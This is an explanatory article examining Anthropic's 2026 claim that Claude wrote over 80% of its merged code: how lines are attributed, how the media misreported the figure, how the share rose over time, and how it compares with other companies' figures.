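# Anthropic's claim that Claude writes most of its code

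## What Anthropic said about its code in June 2026

Anthropic is an American artificial-intelligence company that develops Claude, a large language model. A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce its own text, including computer code. Programmers at other firms pay to use Claude, and Anthropic's own programmers use it too. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May. The share had been in the "low single digits" before February 2025, when Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Code, its coding agent. A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes, runs and tests code in a loop, towards a goal set by a person or another agent.

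The figure drew more attention than a statistic about office practice normally would because Anthropic makes AI. Using AI to write code gets a bank cheaper banking software, but it may get an AI company better AI, which can then write more of the next round of code. Anthropic offered the figure as evidence that AI is already speeding up the development of AI, and most of the argument about it concerns how strong that evidence is.

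### The wording of the claim

The figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that Anthropic published on its website on 4 June 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic. Favaro heads the Anthropic Institute, which the company launched in March 2026, and the report was the institute's first major publication, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Warns AI May Soon Build Itself, Calls for Global Pause Mechanism* (2026).

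Favaro and Clark say that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote "more than 80% of the code we merge into Anthropic's codebase". According to a footnote, this counts lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. The figure is therefore those lines as a share of all the lines Anthropic merged.

The starting point is vaguer. "Low single digits" would ordinarily mean something like 1% to 4%, and no exact value is given, but this hardly affects the size of the change. In about fifteen months, Claude's share rose from a few percent to more than 80%. It kept rising, and by early November Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) was reporting 90%.

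This figure is a share of new code. The codebase also holds everything that Anthropic's programmers merged in earlier years, most of it from before Claude could write much. As an invented example, a company starts the month with 10 million lines, 2 million of them written by an AI, then merges another million, of which the AI wrote 800,000. The AI's share for the month is 80%, but its share of the whole codebase, if nobody deletes anything, is 2.8 million out of 11 million, or about 25%. Anthropic gave no figure for its codebase as a whole. The Deep Dive confused the two shares at the start of its story, where it credited Claude with more than 80% of the code in Anthropic's "own codebase", though it gave the correct version further down.

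### From a broken button to merged code

A small repair is the easiest way to see what it means to merge a line of code. Favaro and Clark give an example of the kind of task a new employee gets: "The export button isn't working, please fix it."

The button might belong to a web application and be meant to save a conversation as a file. A user who has named her conversation "Budget 3/4" clicks it, and nothing happens. This fault, which programmers call a bug, occurs because the program uses the title as the file name, and file names can't contain slashes.

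The application's instructions are in the company's codebase, the collection of text files from which it builds its software. Each row of text in those files is a line. A line often holds one instruction, but it can also be a comment for human readers or a lone closing bracket. It may take a second to write or require a week of investigation. An engineer who picks up the bug works on her own copy of the codebase. She adds one line that replaces slashes with hyphens before the program saves the file. She also adds four lines of code that test the fix by exporting a conversation with a slash in its title and checking that this produces a file, which brings the total to five new lines.

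She saves the five lines as a commit, a labelled record of a change with its author and time. Her colleagues don't have the fix yet, so she opens a pull request, which proposes adding the commit to the shared codebase and shows the change line by line. A colleague reviews the five lines and may object, for example by asking about colons, while the company's computers run the tests. Once the change is approved, someone merges it, making the five lines part of the code everyone else builds on. The button works for users once the company releases the new version to production, the systems that real users and the business depend on.

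Along the way the engineer may have written a forty-line script to count the users who had hit the bug, then thrown it away. Code like that is never merged, so Anthropic's figure doesn't include it.

When a coding agent does the same job, the engineer types the sentence about the export button. The agent finds the code that saves conversations, reproduces the failure, writes the line and the test, runs everything, and tries again if something breaks. It prepares the pull request, the engineer reviews it, and the change is merged. In a simple case like this, all five lines count as Claude's, although the engineer decided that the bug was worth fixing and judged that the fix was good. The claim measures who produced the text of the code and leaves out the work of deciding and checking, however long that takes.

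### What the figure was evidence for

Favaro and Clark were writing mainly about recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human work, and the successor does the same. They write that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable, but they argue that it is getting closer. Public tests show AI systems completing longer and longer tasks, and Anthropic's internal data, including the 80% figure, show staff handing over more of the engineering and experimental work. Claude is still much worse than skilled people at choosing goals, that is, deciding which problems deserve attention, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach.

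Anthropic anticipates the objection that choosing goals is the part that matters. It answers that AI advances mostly through researchers making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and seldom through flashes of insight. It says Claude is good at that kind of work. On this view, development speeds up even if Claude never acquires good judgement about research, because each person directs far more work than before. The argument is weak in its premise that incremental work drives most progress. The 80% figure is based on merged lines, so it supports the claim that people have delegated the coding but has no bearing on that premise, and the rest of the argument needs other evidence.

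The report then describes three possible futures: the trend stalls, AI development becomes largely automatic while people continue to set its direction, or AI systems take over the whole process. It says development is probably heading toward the second. It closes by arguing that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development, if several leading laboratories did so together and could verify one another's compliance.

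Clark emphasized the same point in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, saying "the big story here" was that AI progress would speed up in the coming years. The code figure was supporting material for that argument, but it was short, concrete and a little startling, and it spread much more widely than the argument did.

### "Four-fifths of the code it published"

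Many readers saw the claim in different words. On 7 June, three days after the report, The Economist published an article on recursive self-improvement whose first paragraph credits Claude with writing "more than four-fifths of the code [Anthropic] published in May". The article appeared online under two headlines, as The Economist's *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026) and *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* (2026), and in the 13 June print edition as "Over and over". A day later, the Argentine newspaper La Nación published a Spanish version, *¿Escapará pronto la inteligencia artificial al control humano?* (2026).

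The Economist gets the four-fifths (80%) figure, the month and the "low single-digits" right, and it attributes the claim to Anthropic, but the word "published" is misleading. Publishing code normally means putting it where outsiders can read or download it, as open-source projects do. Anthropic counted code that it had merged, and a company can merge a change and run it on its own servers for years without showing it to anyone. The five-line repair to the export button would be counted even if no outsider ever saw it. "Published" therefore means "merged" here, and the sentence doesn't show how much of its code Anthropic has released.

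Sources also differ on the date. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, says the report came out on a Thursday, which fits 4 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) gives Wednesday. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dates the claim itself to May, the month that Anthropic measured. August is also wrong, both for the report and for The Economist's article, but the mistake is understandable because the subject was back in the news that month. TIME published a long feature, Booth's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026), on 7 August. Five days earlier, State of AI published *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026), which dates the report to 4 June.

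### Lines of code, engineers' work and the next Claude

That last title points to a bigger problem than dates. People have restated "Claude wrote 80% of the lines" as a claim that AI has automated 80% of the engineers' work, or that Claude built 80% of the next Claude. Anthropic made neither claim in the report.

The version about work spread through a post that claimed, as breaking news, that Anthropic's president had revealed that 80% of the company's engineers had "moved to agents". State of AI could not trace any such statement to her and concluded that someone had turned a figure about code into a figure about people. The two are not interchangeable because writing code is only part of an engineer's job. Suppose an engineer used to spend 30% of the week writing code. If Claude takes over 80% of that, it frees up 24% of the week, minus the time the engineer now spends instructing Claude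 and checking its output. These numbers are again only an illustration, but no plausible numbers would make Claude's share of the code equal its share of the work unless engineers did nothing but write code.

Claude could write more than 80% of the code while engineers write only slightly less than they used to, or no less, because total output has grown so much. Favaro and Clark also report that a typical engineer's daily output of merged code grew eightfold between 2024 and the spring of 2026. If the 2024 level was 100 lines, nearly all written by people, the 2026 level would be 800. If Claude wrote 80% of those, 160 lines would remain, which is more than the original 100. Other automatic tools wrote some of those 160, and "more than 80%" could mean 88%, which would leave 96, so this calculation does not prove that people write as much code as before.

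Anthropic has studied work separately from lines of code. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people at length and studied how staff used Claude Code, and it published the results that December (Anthropic, 2025). In September 2026 it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026). Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The estimate covers research as well as engineering and refers to August instead of May, so it does not correct the 80% figure. It does show how much a share of lines and a share of work can differ at the same company within a few months. Huxiu's *Anthropic万字爆火长文的三个判断，以及一个值得警惕的阳谋* (2026), a Chinese commentary published within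 days of the report, had already argued that AI writing 80% of the code is not the same as AI completing 80% of the research and development.

The version of the claim about the next Claude comes from headlines. The Next Web reported that Claude writes 80% of "its own code", which blurs the company's code with the model's. Ghosh (2026), in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*, explicitly but wrongly described it as the code used in Claude. Unlike a web application, a language model consists mostly of a huge set of numbers. A training program computes those numbers from data, on many chips over a long time, and neither a person nor Claude writes them.

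Anthropic's codebase includes the programs that train its models, and Claude has worked on training: Favaro and Clark describe it tracking down a setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. But they also describe Claude fixing errors in the interface through which customers' software reaches the model, and reviewing code to catch the kind of bug that has caused incidents on the claude.ai website. The 80% figure combines all this work, so a line that repairs an export button counts as much as a line that changes how the next model learns. Even a count restricted to training code would leave out computing power and the choice of data and experiments, and Favaro and Clark say that Claude falls short in making those choices.

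## How a line of code is counted as Claude's

Claude's share is the number of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, divided by all lines merged to production. Anthropic calls this figure conservative in the footnote that defines it, because its attribution pipeline misses some of Claude's lines and because the remaining lines include auto-generated code as well as human work. Ordinary programs produce auto-generated code from a template or specification.

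The way lines are counted can change Claude's share, as a hypothetical month shows. Suppose Anthropic merges 1,000 lines, of which Claude wrote 840, but the pipeline attributes only 800 to Claude. Other programs generated 100, and people typed the remaining 60. The reported share is 80%, while the true share is 84%. If the question is whether Claude or a person does the writing, the program-generated lines should be excluded. Claude then wrote 840 of 900 lines, or 93%.

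Anthropic has not given the actual figures that the 40 and the 100 stand for. Without them, the footnote is consistent with any share from 80%, if people typed every unattributed line, to 100%, if they typed none. This range also assumes that Claude wrote every line attributed to it, and the footnote doesn't discuss lines wrongly attributed to Claude.

The company's leaders have also put Claude's share at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code, much of which engineers run once and never merge. Suppose that in the invented month they also ran 1,000 lines of throwaway scripts, 980 of them Claude's. Claude would then have written 1,820 of 2,000 lines, or 91%, with no change in the merged code. The two figures are easy to confuse. The Decoder, a technology news site, used the 90% figure in its headline and the 80% figure in its text.

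The choice of denominator used to matter far more. In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the AI-written share at about 50% of merged lines, but closer to 90% of all code that was at all useful, including scripts that run once. This was an informed guess by an AI-safety research group, based on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. If it was right, the choice of denominator could change the share by up to 40 percentage points. It changes the 2026 figure by about ten points, because a share above 80% has little room to rise.

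### Matching code to Claude's sessions

Anthropic has not published the procedure behind the 80%, but it has published one for customers. Companies that pay for Claude Code can connect it to GitHub, a website that hosts code, and see how much of their merged code came from Claude. Anthropic announced this feature in *Comprendere l'impatto di Claude Code con le metriche di contribuzione*, where it wrote that such data had helped it measure its own use, and that 70–90% of code across its teams was "being written with Claude Code assistance". Anthropic may well have used a similar method for the June figure, though it has not confirmed this.

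According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the customers' method compares the lines that a merged pull request added with what Claude produced in Claude Code sessions. It checks sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after it, and ignores differences in spacing, quotation marks and capital letters. Empty lines, lone brackets and files that programs generate, such as build output, don't count.

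This last rule doesn't fit the June report, where at least some auto-generated code stayed in the total and lowered the share. Under the customers' rule, the share for the invented month would be 800 of 900 lines, or 89%. So the two procedures probably differ, even if both work by matching.

Matching misses code from a session more than three weeks before the merge, and the customers' version also misses code that someone got from Claude through the API or another company's tool. Matching can also wrongly credit Claude with a line that an engineer happened to type identically.

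Lines that Claude and an engineer both wrote are harder to count. Under the customers' rule, code no longer counts as Claude's once developers have rewritten more than 20% of it. Suppose Claude fixes the export button with the line `filename = title.replace("/", "-")` and the engineer changes the hyphen to an underscore. She has changed one of 34 characters, so the line still counts as Claude's if the 20% refers to characters, which the documentation doesn't specify. If she rewrites half the line, none of it counts as Claude's, including the half she kept.

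Suppose an engineer wrote a line of code two years ago, and Claude now changes a hyphen in it to an underscore. Software for tracking changes normally shows an edited line as one line deleted and one line added. The added line matches Claude's output, so Claude can get credit for the whole line. The documentation sets a threshold for people who rewrite Claude's code but mentions none for Claude rewriting theirs. Moved code raises the same problem on a larger scale. If Claude moves a 300-line function from one file to another, the pull request shows 300 added lines, even though a person originally wrote them all.

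An engineer can also specify a change so closely, down to the function and the replacement character, that Claude does little more than type it. A line count can't show this, however good the matching. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, a study of public code by Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between AI-generated code, which an AI produced entirely, and AI-involved code, which may mix AI edits with human ones. Anthropic's June wording, "authored by Claude", suggests AI-generated code, while its earlier phrase about "assistance" would cover both.

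### Lines, commits and very large changes

Anthropic could have gotten a very different share by counting commits instead of lines. Suppose the invented month's 1,000 lines arrived in 40 commits. The 800 lines attributed to Claude came in 16 commits of 50 lines each, the 40 missed lines in two, and the generated code in another two. People made the other 20 commits, each of three lines. Claude's share of commits is then 16 out of 40, or 40%. A looser rule would raise that share. The customers' dashboard lists a pull request as made with Claude Code if it contains at least one line from Claude, so a 200-line change with one such line counts the same as a change that Claude wrote entirely.

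Studies have produced conflicting results on whether AI commits are larger than human ones. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, found that they are larger, while Mao and colleagues found that they are smaller. This is probably because the two groups looked at different code. Robbes and colleagues searched for the traces that coding agents leave, whereas Mao and colleagues searched for comments in which programmers mention an AI tool, most often a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT. Someone who pastes in a function from a chatbot probably makes smaller changes than someone who hands an agent the whole task.

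A few commits are enormous. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared 41 commits by OpenHands, an open-source agent, with 58 that people made in the same projects. The agent's median commit added 52 lines and the human one added 28, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio of the means was 8.1 because of extreme outliers, including one commit of 143,802 lines, almost 2,800 times the agent's median.

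When the total is small, a single change of this kind can shift the share a lot. If an engineer copies in a 1,000-line library from elsewhere, the invented month's share drops from 80% to 40%. If Claude instead renames something throughout the codebase and rewrites 4,000 lines in the process, the share rises to 96%. Anthropic merges far more code, so only a far larger change would have the same effect. When Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the work behind pull requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it removed code that developers had imported wholesale or had reverted and then re-applied. That affected only six of 7,524 pull requests and left Epoch's trend unchanged, which is mildly reassuring, although Epoch was measuring estimated effort and not a share of lines.

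Claude may also write more lines than a person would for the same job, which would inflate its share. Kwa (2026), who works at the AI-evaluation organization METR, estimated this effect from an early 2025 trial that randomly allowed or forbade AI on each programming task. Among the ten developers who had tasks of both kinds, finished work added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Kwa's central estimate, which he calls sketchy, is 1.83. Dividing Claude's 840 lines by 1.83 leaves 459, against the 60 that people typed, so Claude's share of the written code falls from 93% to 88%. Dividing by 2.57 instead lowers it to 84%. Extra lines are a serious problem for claims about how much more code engineers produce, but they change a share this high only slightly.

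### Detecting AI code from outside

Nobody outside Anthropic can run these checks on its figure because the codebase and session records are private. Researchers who study public code don't have session records either, so they have to work from traces.

The most direct trace of Claude's work is its name on a commit. Claude Code can add a line to the commit message that names Claude as co-author, and sometimes Claude is listed as the author. Khosravani and Mockus searched for both in data from more than 180 million public repositories (a repository is a project's files and their history). They found 850,157 Claude Code commits in their October 2025 data. Searching only for Claude as the author would have found 28,154, about one thirtieth of them.

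They also checked 495 detections by hand, covering several agents. Matches on an agent's own account were right every time. Signatures in the message were right in 75% of the sampled cases from October 2025 and 90.5% of those from April 2026. Searches for an agent's name within the author's name were right in 79% and 87%, and some of the errors were human programmers named Claude. Of 146 correct message matches, seven were commits that a person had written with an agent as co-author.

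These checks show how often a detection is right, but not how many AI commits are missed, since there is no complete list of AI commits to compare against. Some are certainly missed, because users can switch the signatures off, and a "squash merge", which combines all the commits in a pull request into one, can erase them. Codex is the extreme case, as Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits by it, while a separate dataset lists 814,522 of its pull requests.

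Robbes and colleagues therefore also looked at pull requests, where branch names and labels can show that an agent was used. They checked about 400 commits and about 400 pull requests by hand and found eight clear false positives among the commits and one among the pull requests. The method accurately detects whether an agent took part, but it gives only a crude measure of how much the agent did. When a pull request shows signs of AI, Robbes and colleagues mark all of its author's commits in it as AI-assisted, including any written by hand. They count a commit as human if someone has removed the traces of AI.

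Another clue is a file of instructions for a coding agent, such as CLAUDE.md, which many projects contain. The file shows that someone prepared the project for an agent, but not whether the agent wrote any of the code or which lines it wrote. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude's files in 21,078 projects, and 63.6% of those also had a commit with Claude's signature. Projects without such a file may still use agents. Robbes and colleagues found agent files in 12% of their projects, and evidence from commits raised their estimate of adoption to 22%. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents from public data, treats its counts for Claude Code as minimums and can't detect some other agents.

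Mao and colleagues identified AI-generated code from comments in which programmers admit to using AI, with words like "generated by ChatGPT". They collected 19,816 files this way, using fixed rules to select some and a language model to judge others. Hand checks of 100 files from each group confirmed 88 of those selected by the rules and 85 of those selected by the model. The researchers then worked out which function or file each comment referred to, and were right for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files. The method misses AI-generated code when programmers don't mention the AI.

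A statistical classifier examines the code itself, so it doesn't depend on a trace or an admission. It may measure how easily a language model can predict each next piece of the text, since text written by a model tends to be easier to predict. It may also look for a uniform style and repeated sequences. Mao and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt how well this works on finished software. They compared AI-generated code with older human code from the same projects and found only small differences in structure, even where the differences were statistically significant. One explanation they suggest is that programmers revise the AI's output until it fits the surrounding code. They didn't test predictability, so a classifier might detect differences that their measures missed. But Anthropic's claim is about individual lines, and a five-line repair gives a classifier very little text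 to examine.

### What Anthropic has not published

Redwood Research had asked Anthropic to publish the share of its code written by Claude in a more formal document, and to specify how the share was measured and what it included. The June footnote partly does this by separating production code from scripts. Several details are still missing, some of which would raise the figure and others lower it.

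| Unpublished detail | Possible effect on Claude's share |
| --- | --- |
| How many of Claude's lines the pipeline misses | The true share is higher than the reported one |
| How much of the remainder is auto-generated | Leaving it out of the total would raise the share |
| Who gets credit when Claude runs a program that generates code | Crediting Claude would raise the share |
| How much a person must rewrite before a line stops being Claude's | A high threshold raises the share, a low one lowers it |
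| Whether code that Claude moved or slightly edited counts as new | Counting it raises the share |
| Whether very large changes stay in the total | Either direction, depending on who made them |
| Whether comments count as lines | Counting them probably raises the share, since Mao and colleagues found more comments in AI-generated files |
| Which parts of the codebase count as production | Either direction |
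| How Anthropic measured the share before Claude Code existed | If it missed code that engineers pasted from a chatbot, the "low single digits" are too low and the rise looks too large |

Anthropic calls the figure conservative because of the first two rows. Errors in some of the other rows could cancel those out, so it is unclear whether the figure is conservative overall. Only a very large error would overturn the basic claim, though. In the invented month, 900 lines were written by either Claude or a person. For Claude to have written only half of them, a person would have to have written 390 of the 800 lines attributed to Claude. Moved functions and small edits seem unlikely to account for that many. The difference between 80% and 90% is much less reliable, because leaving out the generated files would almost account for it.

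## How the share rose, and what other companies report

For more than a year before the June report, people at Anthropic had been giving figures for how much code AI wrote or soon would write. The figures don't rise steadily over time. An engineer's figure was "pretty much 100%" in January 2026 and the company's was "more than 80%" in May, but the two figures measured different things.

### The forecast of March 2025

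The first figure is a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025. The think tank published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Asked what AI would do to employment, Amodei took programming as his example because AI was making the most progress there. He thought that in three to six months the world would reach a point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it.

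The first deadline was therefore 10 September 2025 at the latest, and the second was 10 March 2026. Only the first prediction can be proved wrong, because the second was about what "may" happen. Three days after the predictions, Fortune (2025) left out the "may" when it wrote in a photo caption that AI would be writing all code by "this time next year".

Amodei didn't define "the code", name a company or say whether a line had to be merged to count. Since his answer was about jobs across the economy, the phrase most naturally means the code that programmers everywhere write for a living, and Fortune read it that way, as 90% of "all the code produced". He said programmers would still have to specify what an app should do, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure, and that AI would make them more productive as long as they did those things, so he wasn't predicting that 90%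 of them would lose their jobs. He expected AI to take over those tasks eventually, but gave no date.

### Whether the forecast came true

AI's share of code in general fell far short of the forecast. In the autumn of 2025, The Information, a technology news site, asked Claude about the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but later reporting also suggests a lower share. In January 2026, more than four months after the deadline, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) said that many software companies outside the leading AI labs were reporting much lower figures than the labs. The forecast may have been right for some kinds of code. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs an AI startup, told The Information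 that he wouldn't be surprised by 90% for front-end code, which runs the part of a website or app that users interact with, if code that AI had only drafted was included.

Amodei defended the forecast by pointing to Anthropic's own code. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of it, and that people had thought his forecast false because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In another interview that autumn, he told Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said that it did on many teams, but "not uniformly". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's headline, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, omits that qualification.

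MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes him as saying that a company whose AI writes 90% of the code usually needs just as many engineers as before, and may need more, because each can get more done. That is a reasonable answer to an objection about jobs, but neither it nor a list of three different percentages shows that Claude wrote 90% of the code.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tried to check this, and is the source of the October 2025 estimate that AI wrote about 50% of Anthropic's merged lines. He counted the kind of code that employees sometimes write or might have written, and left out code that AI models produce for training other models. He thought that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Amodei's "many teams" can be true even if the company's average is much lower. For example, if three teams in ten are at 90%, the other seven are at 33%, and all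 ten merge the same amount, the share for the whole company is about 50%.

The later figures fit Greenblatt's estimate better than Amodei's, even though Greenblatt was working from outside Anthropic and Amodei could have looked the number up. If Claude had already been writing 80% or 90% of merged lines in September 2025, its share would hardly have moved by May 2026, when Anthropic put it at more than 80%, even though engineers there spent those eight months handing Claude longer tasks and merging much more code. Amodei didn't say which count he meant, but he was probably using the wider one, which includes scripts and experiments. Greenblatt also put that share closer to 90%, so Amodei may have been roughly right.

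For merged code, the forecast probably missed its deadline even at Anthropic. The company later reported a share above 90% for September 2026, eighteen months after the forecast and a year after its last deadline. Greenblatt had expected the wait to be nine to fifteen months, ending in June 2026. That may also have been slightly too early, but it may have been right, because the May figure of "more than 80%" leaves out some of Claude's lines.

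Greenblatt also estimated how bad the miss was. He read "three to six months" as a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, which leaves 35% for what actually happened. He guessed that his own forecast, if he had written one down, would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability, or about 75%. The miss was an ordinary one, and Greenblatt was more concerned that Amodei hadn't admitted it. Amodei has an incentive to make AI progress look fast, and Anthropic's plans for reducing the risks of AI depend partly on people trusting what it tells them about its models.

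At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei made a new forecast, this time about software engineering as a whole rather than just writing code. According to Nolan, he said the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of that work from start to finish, which would mean January 2027 at the latest. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, has given a longer timeline, projecting that AI will generate 95% of all code within five years.

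### The figures for 2026

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months. He had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, and he no longer made even small edits by hand. He put the share for the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%". An Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan a lower figure for the whole company, 70–90%, and said Claude wrote about 90% of Claude Code's own code.

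Cherny's figure for himself is plausible, but he leads the team that makes the tool, so he is not a typical engineer. The spokesperson's range is more useful, though nobody explained what it covered. That range, and the identical one Anthropic gave its customers, could run from the team that uses Claude least to the team that uses it most, or could reflect uncertainty about one average. Amodei had used the same numbers four months earlier, so they are weak evidence of how fast the share was rising.

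The newest figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October 2026 for its planned stock-market listing. US law requires this document before a company sells shares to the public. The French publication LeMagIT reported a figure of 90% the next day in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a headline that confuses Anthropic's code with Claude's own. According to an amended version of the filing dated 2 November, which Europa Press quotes in Spanish, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

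A "contribution" could be a line, a commit or a pull request. But in the same filing, Anthropic reports that the volume of code contributed to its codebase per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. "Contributed" there refers to code entering the shared codebase, so the 90% probably refers to merged lines too, as the May figure does. Both figures are minimums, so Claude's share could have risen from 81% to 99% between May and September, or from 89% to 91%.

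| Period | Figure | Who gave it | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Anthropic, in June 2026 | Merged lines |
| August 2025 | 60% | Anthropic's staff, in a survey | Work in which they use Claude |
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Amodei | Anthropic's code, not defined further |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Greenblatt | Merged lines, estimated from outside |
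| January 2026 | 100% | Cherny | His own code |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | Anthropic's spokesperson | Anthropic's code, not defined further |
| May 2026 | More than 80% | Anthropic | Merged lines |
| Up to June 2026 | 90% or more | Anthropic's leaders | All code, including scripts and experiments |
| September 2026 | More than 90% | Anthropic, in the S-1 | Code contributions, probably merged lines |

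Claude's share of merged lines is the best series to follow. It rose from low single digits to about 50%, then to more than 80%, and probably to more than 90%. The 50% is a guess, but the other figures come from Anthropic's own records. The 60% from Anthropic's staff survey doesn't belong in this series because it is a share of work, not of code.

### From copied snippets to agents

Anthropic attributes the rise mainly to changes in the tool. From 2023 until early 2025, its staff used Claude as a chatbot. An engineer fixing the export button from the earlier example would describe the bug, paste in the code that saves conversations, copy Claude's suggestion into her editor and run the tests. If they failed, she would paste in the error message and try again. This became tedious when a change ran to a few hundred lines rather than a few. After Claude Code arrived in February 2025, Claude could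 open the files, change them and run the code itself, so error messages went straight back to it. By the spring of 2026, agents were working for hours and delegating parts of the job to other agents.

The timing fits this explanation. Anthropic reports that the number of lines merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. METR measures a task's length by how long a person would need to do it. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes, which an engineer might finish almost as quickly as she could explain them. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours. The models succeed about half the time at these lengths, so an engineer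 still has to check their work.

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) points to a similar jump on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real bugs from open-source projects. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of them, while Claude 4.5 solved 74.2% by early 2026. The paper argues that such improvements can cause AI use to rise sharply once the models are good enough to be worth using. The share's rise from a few percent to a large majority in little more than a year seems to fit that pattern.

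Anthropic's staff also have reasons to use Claude that most programmers don't. As Greenblatt points out, they may use it as much as they can, both to learn how to get the most out of it and to test their own product. That would raise Claude's share of the code even on tasks where it saves them no time.

Raising Claude's share by ten points takes much more code when the share is already high. Suppose people always type 100 lines a day. Claude needs to write 11 lines a day to reach a 10% share, 25 to reach 20%, 400 to reach 80%, and 900 to reach 90%. A rise from 80% to 90% therefore looks modest on a chart even though Claude's output has more than doubled.

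### Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and public code

The figures from other companies are mostly older than Anthropic's. Koren and colleagues report that in October 2024 AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at Google, and engineers then reviewed and accepted it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put AI's share of Microsoft's code at about 30% in April 2025, and Salesforce has given a similar figure. Neither Google's figure nor Microsoft's comes with a rule for deciding which lines count as AI-generated.

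The OpenAI figure covers one person, a researcher who posts under the name Roon and said in January 2026 that AI wrote 100% of his code. The only comparable figure in the table is Cherny's statement about himself. Startups can reach very high shares even across their whole codebase, because almost none of it is older than the AI tools. Garry Tan, who heads the startup investor Y Combinator, said that AI had written at least 95% of the code at roughly a quarter of the startups in its winter 2025 group.

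Daniotti and colleagues estimated the share for public code from the commits of 170,000 developers on GitHub. As Koren and colleagues summarize it, AI wrote about 29–30% of the Python functions that US contributors produced at the end of 2024. The shares in other countries were lower. The study appeared in *Science* in January 2026, and Nolan reported that month that AI "now" wrote about 29% of these functions, alongside Anthropic's figure of 70–90%. But the 29% was a year old and dates from before Claude Code existed, so part of the gap between the two figures comes from improvements in the tools during 2025. Those improvements also explain part of the gap between Anthropic's figure and Microsoft's 30%, which was nine months old.

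At the end of 2024, AI was writing more than a quarter of Google's new code and almost 30% of American Python functions on GitHub, while Claude's share at Anthropic was in the low single digits. The others probably counted short suggestions and pasted snippets that Anthropic's attribution missed or left out, since it would be strange for a company that makes a coding model to use AI so much less than everyone else. If AI's real share at Anthropic was already around 30%, the rise to more than 80% by May 2026 was still very fast, but much less dramatic than a rise from 3%.

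## How Claude's code is written, checked and merged

Claude now reviews most of the code it writes. People at Anthropic still choose what to build and which parts of the codebase need human approval, but some changes merge without it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the process. It covers the team that builds Claude Code, which keeps its code separate from the company's main codebase, so other teams may work somewhat differently.

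### From a request to a merged change

A change usually starts with a person's request, such as the one to fix the export button. The person says what they want and Claude works out most of how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured this division in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Anthropic's own engineers may well delegate more than these users did.

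Claude sometimes makes changes that nobody specifically requested. Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, gave an example in a talk summarized by the technology publisher O'Reilly. She had introduced a small bug, and when she went to fix it, she found that a colleague's Claude had already fixed it. The colleague had set up a scheduled task in which Claude looks for feedback that has gone unanswered for 24 hours and opens a pull request to address it.

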